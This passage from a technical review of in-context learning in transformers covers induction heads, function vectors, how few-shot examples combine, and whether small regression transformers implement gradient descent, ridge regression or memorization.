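However, the version without the answer probably favors Hapax. Whenever the loss counts in Hapax training, the correct token is one that has not yet followed the current token in that context. Training therefore discourages repeats, and six of the model's ten heads with the most induction-like attention lowered the probability of the token they attended to. This bias helps the model when the correct answer is never among the examples and hurts it when the answer often is, so neither kind of prompt cleanly measures how well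 the model understands the task. On sentiment classification, Hapax scored 17.4% on ordinary prompts, against 64.6% for the normal model. With the correct label excluded from the examples, Hapax scored 36.8% and the normal model 2.7%.

The word-form and translation tasks are better evidence, because the answer is rarely in the examples and excluding it changes almost nothing. Hapax was ahead on these tasks in both versions. It turned present-tense verbs into the past tense with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for the other model. A model can evidently acquire this kind of in-context learning with far less copying. But accuracy was low on many other tasks (about 2% for Polish to English in both models), so we can't conclude much from the experiment about the harder things that large models learn in context.

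The timing supports the same conclusion. In two further training runs, the normal model's improvement between tokens 50 and 500 peaked at step 1,600, or about 3.4 billion tokens, inside the window that Olsson and colleagues had reported. The Hapax models never had this jump. Their improvement stayed near zero and later turned negative, so they had no in-context learning by the 2022 score. When Şahin and colleagues computed the same measure only on tokens that copying cannot predict, the jump disappeared from the normal model too. With the answer excluded, accuracy on the abstractive tasks stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both models at the same time.

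A defender of the 2022 hypothesis could reply that Hapax only discourages exact copying, so looser induction could have survived. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that ignores near-matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It left out 52.5% of the tokens, and accuracy on ordinary prompts fell to 10.9%. The drop could mean that looser copying matters, or that the model had lost too much of its training signal. Word translation nevertheless improved, to 7.9%, which is hard to explain if translation depends on looser copying.

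The other reply is that a normal model may still rely on induction for tasks that a Hapax model does another way. This seems right for at least part of the circuit. Ablating just the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax models lost accuracy more gradually. Two models with similar average accuracy can therefore depend on their components to very different degrees. The result doesn't show that the abstractive tasks depend on copying, though, because previous-token heads also feed components other than induction heads.

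The induction circuit still explains some of a model's behavior. Testers can use it to predict that a normally trained model will tend to repeat an unfamiliar surname, and that the labels in a prompt will bias its answer towards those labels. But the circuit doesn't explain how the model gets from "Egypt" to "Cairo". The 2022 score made the circuit look more general than it is because copying can predict almost a third of ordinary text, and a score averaged over all tokens mostly reflects that third.

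## Function vectors and how a few examples set the task

To get from "Egypt" to "Cairo", a model has to combine the word "Egypt" with the information that the task is to name a capital. Two groups found that a single vector can carry much of the information about the task. When they took the vector from a prompt with examples and put it into a prompt without any, the model often still did the task. Todd, Li and colleagues called it a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Hendel, Geva and Globerson called a closely related vector a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023).

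### Extracting a vector for antonyms

Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. A prompt might read "wet → dry, early → late, full → empty, tall →", and the model should continue with "short". Todd and colleagues extract the vector as follows:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly. For each attention head, average the output at the last token. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so whatever is specific to "tall" tends to average out, and what the prompts have in common remains.
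2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "wet → late, early → empty, full → dry, tall →". The pairs no longer show what the task is, so the model is less likely to answer "short".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is p("short" | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p("short" | shuffled prompt). Do this for every head, average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads that score highest.
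4. Add up the antonym averages of those heads. The sum is the function vector.
5. Give the model "tall →" with no examples, and add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

Step 5 is a form of steering, which some researchers model as a change in prior belief about the task. Because step 3 averages over tasks, every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs change from task to task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads.

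On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures only count questions the model gets right with ten examples, so they show roughly how much of its ten-example performance the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym 0.3% of the time on its own and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector.

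Hendel and colleagues took the whole residual stream at the last arrow, rather than selected heads, after one of the middle layers. They used it to overwrite the same position in a prompt without examples. Because a vector from "tall →" might contain something about "tall", they extracted it with one query and tested it on others. Across 18 tasks, the models kept around 80–90% of their normal accuracy, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor a vector. Todd and colleagues had much less success with whole states (9.5% in GPT-J), but they added an average to the existing state instead of replacing it.

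In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the examples in place and inserted a vector for a different task. The examples mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet, as in "a → b", and the vector came from prompts that mapped each letter to its capital, as in "a → A". The model could still attend to the examples, but it followed the vector and gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

### What a working vector leaves open

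Adding the vector is enough to make the model do the task in a new prompt, but the layers after that point must use the vector to produce the answer. The vector contains no list of opposites, and Todd and colleagues found that it had far less effect when they added it in late layers.

Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a reference in a computer program, which calls a function stored elsewhere. On this view, the vector is part of task recognition. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports the comparison with results from 12 tasks and six models. Function vectors worked best on tasks that the models could already do fairly well without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), and the paper concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities. That seems likely, but some tasks may be easier than others, which would improve performance both with function vectors and without examples.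 Hendel and colleagues instead describe the vector as something like the coefficients that a learning algorithm fits to its data. Results on antonyms can't distinguish between the two views, because any large model has already learned about opposites in training.

The more serious gap is that the extraction doesn't show how the model gets from the examples to a task. The averages in step 1 record only the result, because by the last token the model has already processed the examples and selected a task. Predicting what the model will do with unclear or contradictory examples requires knowing how it computes the vector. Hendel and colleagues wrote that they could not explain how the transformer forms or uses the vector.

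### Function-vector heads and induction heads

To test whether the heads behind the function vector matter in ordinary prompts, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head a function-vector score, based on the test with shuffled answers, and an induction score, which measured how closely the head's attention followed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

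The top 2% of heads on each score were largely different, with no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads. Removing induction heads lowers accuracy, but some of the removed heads may also carry function vectors, so simple ablations are misleading.

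Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while protecting the top 2% of the other group. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. The gap between function-vector and induction heads grew with model size, and hardly existed in the smallest model. However, the loss-based score that Olsson and colleagues had used in 2022 depended more on induction heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

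The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because they are chosen for making correct answers more likely, which is close to what the ablation measures, while induction heads are chosen for where they attend on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt mostly tested on tasks they had not used for scoring, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The result for induction heads is more reliable because it compares them with random heads.

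Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because attention has to serve several purposes. That would not explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

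They point out that removing induction heads during training could test the stepping-stone idea. The Hapax experiment of Şahin and colleagues comes close to this, and its models copied far less but still learned to translate words and change tenses. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be a necessary first stage, though weak ones might be enough. But accuracy with examples began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before step 16,000, so mature function-vector heads can't be responsible for those early gains.

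### How the examples combine

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information reaches the function-vector heads in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. They treated the prompt as a network whose nodes are the input and output of each example, the new query and the last token. They cut the connection from one position to another by replacing the keys and values that the second position reads from the first with those from a prompt of random words. To test whether a set of connections was sufficient, they cut all the others.

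The simplest hypothesis is that the model processes the examples in parallel. In "France → Paris", the position of "Paris" would collect information from "France" and represent something like "the capital of what came before". The last token would then gather this information from all the examples. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its full accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on naming capital cities and on capitalizing words. Once Bakalova and colleagues restored some connections between examples, the circuits reached at least 90% on all five tasks with ten examples. The same circuits also reached 90% in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

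So the examples first exchange information, mostly in the lower half of the layers, and the last token then aggregates the result. To find out what the last token receives, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information from the examples with information from others. Using other correct pairs of countries and capitals made no difference. Mismatched pairs such as "France → London" made the model fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming the sport a person plays, accuracy stayed above 90% of normal. For that task, the model seems to need only the information that people are paired with sports, which is task recognition of the kind that Pan and colleagues measured with random labels. In the other four tasks the pairing matters, though perhaps only because a correct pair identifies a familiar task.

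The last token's attention to the examples also did not depend on how similar they were to the query, so aggregation in these tasks is not ordinary induction on the query's content.

The exchange between examples matters most when some of them are ambiguous, such as "put → put", which could show either the past tense or copying. When seven of ten examples used such verbs, the full model still gave the correct past tense 95% of the time. The parallel circuit was only 56% accurate, compared with 93% on ordinary verbs. A larger set of connections between examples brought accuracy back up to 89.9%.

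When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information the last token received from clear examples such as "go → went", accuracy fell drastically, even if the replacement came from a prompt in which every example was clear. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the information from ambiguous examples such as "put → put", so the model apparently doesn't rely on these examples picking up the past-tense task from the clear ones. Something about "go → went" must therefore change when ambiguous examples come before it, and accuracy depends on the changed version.

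Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, offer an explanation of what changes. They compute a function vector v for each prompt separately, without averaging over prompts. They then block the last token from attending to any example except the i-th and record the resulting vector vᵢ. For a prompt with n examples, they fit

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

with one weight for each position, shared across many prompts. In Gemma-2 2B the fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the sum and the true vector. When they added the sum to a prompt without examples, it had most of the true vector's effect in the intact model.

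Some of this is built into attention, because a head's output is a weighted sum of values from earlier tokens. The new finding is that one weight per position works across all the heads and prompts at once. The sum doesn't mean that the examples contribute independently, because in the intact model each vᵢ includes any information the i-th example has received from earlier ones.

With ordinary examples, the heads mostly attend more to the recent ones. When some examples are ambiguous, the heads attend more to the clear ones, and much more so if information can pass between the examples. In one past-tense test where three of the ten examples were clear, those three received 32% of the attention on the examples when Wang and colleagues blocked this exchange and 61% when they allowed it.

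To see whether this extra attention makes the vector better, they took queries and keys from one run and values from another. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy that the resulting vector produces, where a is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model and 0 if they come from the model without exchange, and b is the same for the values. The contribution of attention is then

½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)].

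In the Gemma-2 and Llama 3 families, this contribution was usually larger and more consistently positive than that of the values, which sometimes made the vector worse. The exchange therefore seems to help mainly by directing attention to the examples that make the task clear. This explanation is partial and covers only simple one-step tasks, but testers can use it to predict that a clear example in an ambiguous prompt should influence the answer considerably more than its share of the prompt suggests.

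### A circuit that strengthens with examples

When a task is to name capitals or form past tenses, a model can use what it has learned about particular words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, instead uses rules that apply to arbitrary words. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp". Under ABB, it repeats the second. The prompt ends after two new words, and the model has to supply the third.

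*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had already described a circuit for this kind of task. Abstraction heads turn words into variables, so that "lamp" becomes something like "the first item". Symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads find the word that the predicted variable stands for. Wessel examined how the circuit changes as the number of examples grows. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on ABA was 17% with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten. Mostly the same heads had the largest effects at each stage of the circuit as examples were added, and those effects grew, by up to eight times in one case. However, Wessel measured the effects only on prompts that the model answered correctly, which excludes most of the prompts with one example.

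The patching experiments do not have this problem. Wessel saved the outputs of the circuit's heads on prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with one example or none. Accuracy on ABA, in percent, was:

| Model and prompt | No patch | Symbolic induction heads | Retrieval heads | All stages | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, no examples | 1.0 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
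| Gemma 2 2B, one example | 16.5 | 70.5 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 2.5 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one example | 59.5 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, no examples | 0.0 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, one example | 27.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

("All stages" leaves out the abstraction heads when there are no examples, because these heads write to the third word of each example.)

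Some of the improvement could come from copying the answer from one prompt to the other, since both ended with the same two words. Wessel therefore also patched the symbolic induction heads from prompts that followed the same rule with entirely different words. In Llama, accuracy without examples was 38.5%, about the same as with matching words, so these heads must carry something about the rule itself. The evidence is weaker for the other models, with accuracy of 23% in Gemma and only 1% in Qwen.

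Wessel also connected the circuit to function vectors. Adding a function vector for ABA to Gemma, without examples, raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was only 13% if Wessel also ablated the retrieval heads, and 65% if she ablated the symbolic induction heads. The vector can evidently do much of what the symbolic induction heads do, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. These results warrant caution because Wessel had multiplied the vector by 25. At its natural strength, it raised accuracy to just 2%.

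Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit already present in the weights. In one sense this must be true, because the examples don't change the weights. The more interesting claim is that the same heads perform the task with one example as with ten, and that no new stage becomes active in between. Patching from the ten-example run into prompts without examples shows that the later stages can use a rule once they have it. It doesn't show how the model finds the rule, because the model had already found it in the ten-example run.

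### Tasks that one vector does not capture

Function vectors clearly failed on some of the tasks that Todd and colleagues tested in 2023. GPT-J learned from ten examples to put the last verb in a list into the past tense, with 89% accuracy. With the function vector and no examples, its accuracy was 18%. For the plural of the last noun, the figures were 90% and 28%.

When a vector fails like this, a different single vector may still work. On the task of naming the capital of the last country in a list, accuracy was 32% with ten examples and 15% with the extracted vector. Todd and colleagues then built another vector by adding the vector for copying the last item to the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracting the one for copying the first item. This vector reached 60%, so the model could do the task much better than it had with ten examples. In newer models, too, success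 varies widely between tasks. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, function vectors for the past tense gave 82–98% accuracy, while the vector for naming the category a word belongs to gave 8.5% in one Llama model.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, have a theory of which tasks should fail. They propose that an inserted task vector acts like one example, blended from all the originals. In a simplified transformer, the prediction from a single example with input x and output y is proportional to

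y (x · q),

where q is the query. The query can change the size of this prediction, but its direction is always that of y or its opposite. Imagine a task that translates French words into English and English words into French. "Chien" should give "dog" and "dog" should give "chien", and no single direction serves for both unless the two words lie along the same line. Dong and colleagues constructed tasks that exceed this limit and confirmed that task vectors fail on them in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts with examples improved performance.

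The simplified model cannot be the whole explanation, though. It also seems to imply that a single vector couldn't work for naming capitals, since every country needs a different answer, yet a single vector works well. Presumably the later layers of a real model look up the capital, so the vector doesn't have to contain it.

A function vector may also not carry over to a different question format. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other prompt templates in GPT-J, and their vectors still gave 40% accuracy without examples, but those templates varied only the wording and punctuation around the pairs. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones and found that the function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. It also found vectors that represent a concept more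 consistently across formats, but these come from different heads than the ones that drive in-context learning. A monitor that looks for the antonym vector from one format could therefore easily miss a model producing antonyms in another.

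## Gradient descent inside small regression transformers

Hendel and colleagues compared a task vector to the coefficients that a learning algorithm fits to its data. Linear regression is good for testing that comparison because the coefficients are ordinary numbers and the candidate algorithms have textbook formulas. Researchers train a small transformer on many regression problems, each with its own hidden coefficients, then try to work out how it uses the examples in its prompt to solve a new problem. One popular answer is gradient descent, the method that sets a network's weights during training.

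### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y at x = 3. We fit a line y = wx, starting from w = 0. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the n pairs:

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent moves w in the direction that lowers this loss, with a step size η:

new w = w − (η/n) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

At w = 0 the errors are −2 and −4, so the sum is −2 · 1 − 4 · 2 = −10. With η = 0.2, w becomes 1, and the prediction at x = 3 is 3. The line through both pairs has slope 2 and predicts 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to 6.

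One attention layer can change its prediction in exactly this way, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Their layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the division in the usual formula, so a token's weight is simply the match between query and key. Each example is one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the question is the token (3, 0). With suitably chosen weights, the layer works as follows:

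1. Keys and queries keep x and drop y. The question matches the two examples with strengths 1 · 3 = 3 and 2 · 3 = 6.
2. The value at each example is its error under the starting line, w xᵢ − yᵢ. Here the values are −2 and −4.
3. The head multiplies each value by its match and adds the results: −2 · 3 − 4 · 6 = −30.
4. The output matrix multiplies this by η/n = 0.1 and writes −3 into the empty place in the question's token. Reversing the sign gives the prediction, 3.

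For a question x, the layer computes (η/n) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ x. This is −x times the change in w from the gradient step, so the layer and the gradient step agree on every prompt with n pairs. The network never stores w as a separate number.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new line's prediction from each y, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). If only the examples supply keys and values, a second layer with the same weights takes another gradient descent step on these remainders. The slope rises to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

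### The same answer from ridge regression

Ridge regression minimizes the summed squared error plus a penalty λw² that keeps the slope small. It has an exact solution:

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ).

With λ = 5, our prompt gives 10 / (5 + 5) = 1, and the prediction at x = 3 is again 3. Testing more prompts may not distinguish the two methods. The gradient step gives 0.1 · Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the methods agree whenever Σ xᵢ² = 5, regardless of the y values. The inputs 1 and 2 meet this condition, so changing only their labels would never reveal a difference.

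The two methods give different weights on the prompt (1, 2), (1, 2). Since Σ xᵢyᵢ = 4 and Σ xᵢ² = 2, the gradient step gives w = 0.4, while ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives 4/7, about 0.571. They differ because ridge regression adjusts for Σ xᵢ² and a single gradient step does not. This prompt rules out a penalty of 5, but a penalty of 8 would also give 0.4, so both prompts are needed to rule out every penalty.

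Random test prompts can easily miss such differences. If each prompt has many examples from the same distribution, Σ xᵢ² varies little relative to its size, and a single penalty can give nearly the same predictions as a single step size on all of them. To identify the algorithm, researchers need prompts on which the candidate algorithms give different predictions, or evidence from the weights.

### Comparing trained weights with the construction

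von Oswald and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence. They trained single linear attention layers on problems with ten input variables and ten examples, drawing new coefficients each time. They then compared each layer with one gradient step, using the step size that worked best on average. On 10,000 new problems, the losses were the same and the predictions almost identical. The predictions also responded in nearly the same way to changes in the question, which for a linear model means that the fitted coefficients were close.

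They recognized that the algorithms could still differ, so they ran three further tests. In the first, they rescaled the trained weights, which then matched the construction. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. In the second, they used larger inputs than in training, and the trained layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount. This is useful evidence because ridge regression would behave differently. If we multiply all the numbers in our first prompt by 10, the gradient step gives a slope of 100, while ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives 1.98. In the third test, they applied the layer repeatedly, with a damping factor, and its loss fell just as it did for repeated gradient steps.

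Together, these tests make a strong case that the single layer learns a gradient step, though its architecture leaves few alternatives. A linear attention layer can only multiply and add, so it can't carry out the division in ridge regression. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training would produce gradient descent in a network that could do more.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer:

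x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x,

where the columns of X are the example inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. For a five-layer network, the researchers had to fit ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss, so the case for five layers rests mainly on similar outputs. With softmax attention and normalization, as in standard transformers, the match was also worse.

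Ordinary text does not put x and y into the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues gave each its own token, a two-layer network performed like one step of gradient descent, not two. During training, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token before the network's loss fell. The researchers infer that the first layer pairs each x with its y by copying between neighbouring tokens, and that the second layer takes the gradient step. The previous-token head in the induction circuit copies information in a similar way.

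### Predicting a sequence

All these networks were trained directly on regression problems. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) instead studied transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains our two pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its last item is the question. In the experiments the items were vectors, and in the simplest case a hidden matrix mapped each vector to the next.

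The paper's hypothesis is that training on next-token prediction gives the transformer an inner learner. As the sequence arrives, this learner uses gradients to fit a matrix Φ that minimizes

Σ ½ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²,

and the transformer uses Φ to predict the next item. The paper calls this mesa-optimization, though the inner objective is only prediction error.

The hypothesis implies that early layers must join neighbouring items. In trained transformers with seven softmax attention layers, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. The hypothesis predicts this result, but many other ways of predicting a sequence would also need the previous item.

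Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved when training produces such a learner in a small case. They studied one linear attention layer on sequences whose hidden matrix multiplies each coordinate by a number of absolute value 1, so that no coordinate grows or shrinks. If the coordinates of the first vector are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments, training converges to a layer that performs exactly one gradient step on the inner loss, starting from Φ = 0. The proof assumes that the layer's initial weights have a convenient diagonal structure, but simulations with random initial weights ended with a similar structure.

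The resulting learner can still be a poor one. If the first vector comes from a normal distribution, the predictions are on average one fifth of the correct values, however long the context. To see why, let x be the starting size of a coordinate and s the step size that training settles on. In a long sequence, the layer predicts the correct value multiplied by sx². The best s for that coordinate would be 1/x², but one s has to serve all sizes. The training loss is lowest at

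s = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶],

which is 3/15, or 1/5, for a standard normal distribution. Since x² averages 1, the factor sx² averages 1/5. If instead each first vector has a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, one s fits every case and the layer learns to predict correctly.

Zheng and colleagues also proved that training doesn't lead to plain gradient descent if every sequence starts with the same vector of ones. Their simulations suggest that the layer then learns a preconditioned version, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions. So the same architecture and training objective can produce different algorithms, depending on the data. These results apply to one layer without softmax, and they leave deeper models to future work.

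### The dispute over the algorithm

A full transformer can implement more algorithms than a linear attention layer. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a transformer trained on problems with 20 input variables came close to least squares, which is ridge regression without a penalty. Its error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, whereas least squares makes no error with 20 or more. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate ridge regression and least squares to any precision.

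*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes two other candidates from recent work, gradient descent and Newton's method. Newton's method sets the size of its step by dividing the gradient by the curvature of the loss. On our first prompt, the gradient is −5 and the curvature is 2.5, so it reaches the exact slope, 2, in one step. According to the paper, it remains unclear whether conclusions from simplified models apply to standard transformers, though these improve at rates reminiscent of such step-by-step algorithms. Hill, Eyre and Creager reject least squares in the title of their workshop paper, *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*.

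Some of these claims are compatible. A construction only shows that suitable weights exist, so there can be one construction for gradient descent and another for ridge regression. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that whether training finds such weights is a separate question.

Part of the dispute may also be about names. Starting from zero, one gradient step predicts

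(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

which is a sum of the example labels, weighted by how similar each example is to the question. We could equally well call this copying the labels of similar examples. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the gradient-descent account to classification with one softmax attention layer. In their account, the layer takes a gradient step in a transformed space, and the step is smaller if many examples lie close to the question. Most of their trained layers did attend to similar examples and copy the labels. Others learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels, so even one layer trained on one kind of task can arrive at different strategies.

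The two descriptions first differ at the second step, where gradient descent uses the remaining errors while a network that copies labels still uses the labels. In our first prompt, a second layer performing gradient descent would use the errors 1 and 2 instead of the labels 2 and 4. Researchers could look for these errors in the activations of a deeper network and change them to see whether the prediction changes too.

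### When models memorize their training tasks

Some regression transformers rely on memorized training tasks instead of fitting a line. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers trained on a fixed set of D tasks with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that each prompt comes from one of the D training tasks and weights those tasks by how well they fit the examples. The generalizing predictor allows for any task from the distribution that the training tasks came from. For linear regression, this predictor is ridge regression.

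Suppose the training tasks were lines with slopes 1 and 4, with noise of variance 1. On our first prompt, the squared errors sum to 5 for slope 1 and to 20 for slope 4. The memorizing predictor therefore gives slope 1 about 99.9% of the weight and predicts a value within 0.01 of 3, almost exactly what the gradient step gives. If the slopes were drawn from a standard normal distribution, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of 1, and it predicts 5.

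Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers mostly memorized when trained on few tasks and generalized when trained on many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the models first generalized and then switched to memorizing later in training. A later version of a model can therefore be worse at new tasks than an earlier one, even while its training loss improves.

They explain this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. After S training steps, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

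γ S^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − (C_M − C_G),

where L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and C is a penalty for its complexity. The subscripts M and G stand for memorizing and generalizing. Memorizing usually has the lower loss but is more complex, because it requires storing every task. The complexity term dominates early on, and the loss term grows with training. More tasks make memorizing more complex, so the switch comes later. Models with wider MLPs memorized more, which the equation captures with a smaller complexity penalty.

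For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three numbers to the outputs of models from 11 training runs. They predicted a transformer's next output by averaging the two ideal predictors, weighted by these odds. In linear regression, this explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions, including under conditions not used in the fit. The results were similarly good when the task was to infer the mix of balls in an urn or to classify items.

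The theory of Wurgaft and colleagues, like that of Riechers and colleagues, predicts learned adaptation without reference to the network's internals. It works when two strategies explain most of the behaviour and the prompts come from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues had to estimate complexity by compressing code and data, and they regard the assumed link between this estimate and complexity inside a transformer as a crucial limitation.

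### Whether language models do the same

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of weights makes a transformer do gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text gives a language model such weights. The regression results support the first claim, but Shen and colleagues argue that these results offer little support for the second.

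Their objection about training seems right. Researchers trained the regression transformers only on prompts made of example pairs, and later tested them on the same kind of task. Such prompts are rare in the text used to train a language model, so it may learn a different procedure.

They also object that the construction fixes η/n in the weights, although n changes from prompt to prompt. If our layer, with its factor of 0.1, received each of the two pairs three times, it would reach a slope of 3, whereas a gradient step on the average loss would still give 1. A model could perhaps adjust for this in another layer, but the construction doesn't show how.

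Another objection is that the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices are much less sparse. This is weaker evidence because a network can use rotated coordinates for its residual stream, which fills in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. As von Oswald and colleagues noted, only certain products of the matrices have to match those in the construction.

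Shen and colleagues then note that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on the average loss ignores order, so it can't match them exactly. A version that takes one example at a time is sensitive to order too. With a step size of 0.2, the pairs (1, 2), (1, 4) give a slope of 1.12, and the reverse order gives 1.04. Shen and colleagues included such variants when they compared ten orderings of eight news-classification examples on LLaMA-7B, and they report that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to order.

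They also found that in-context learning and fine-tuning changed LLaMA-7B's outputs differently across datasets and numbers of examples. This is good evidence that examples in a prompt don't act like ordinary fine-tuning of the model or its obvious parts. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small implicit model within the activations, which the regression transformers appear to perform.

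The comparison also depends on which version of gradient descent is used. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on the layers after it, but a model reading a prompt has not yet run those layers when it computes the early one. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar et al., 2024) tested a procedure that follows this order and found it significantly more similar to in-context learning, though this is still only a similarity in behaviour.

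### Context rewritten as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a result that covers any transformer, including language models. In each transformer block, attention passes its output to an MLP, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output at the question without the context, and a′ the output with it. As long as a is not zero,

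W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, with ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

In one dimension, with W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 3, the left side is 6. The formula gives ΔW = 4, so the right side is (2 + 4) · 1 = 6. The block's output is therefore the same as if the context had been absent and the weights had been different. (This leaves out the connections that carry the residual stream past each layer, for which the full theorem adds a second update.)

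The equation is true, but it also holds for a block with random weights that reads a meaningless prompt, so it can't explain why trained models learn from examples and untrained ones don't. Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never performs the weight update. They show that the updates for successive tokens have the form of gradient descent, but add that any series of updates can take this form with a suitable loss at each step.

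An intervention would help show whether a weight update is part of the mechanism, but the model stores no ΔW that researchers could ablate or patch. They can change the attention output a′, which changes ΔW by definition, but this would not show whether the model uses an update. The general result is best understood as an identity.

Dherin and colleagues confirmed that both sides of the identity agree to about one part in a million in a ten-layer transformer, which mainly checks the arithmetic. They also compared the implied updates with real fine-tuning on the same regression examples. The two pointed in similar directions and reduced the loss in similar ways, which the identity does not guarantee. This suggests that the trained network's response to examples resembles learning on the task, at least for linear regression. They did not run this comparison on a language model.

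### Building the inner learner in

Engineers can also specify the inner learner themselves. In their 2023 work on sequences, von Oswald and colleagues designed a mesa-layer, in which each attention head solves a regression problem. It finds the Φ that minimizes

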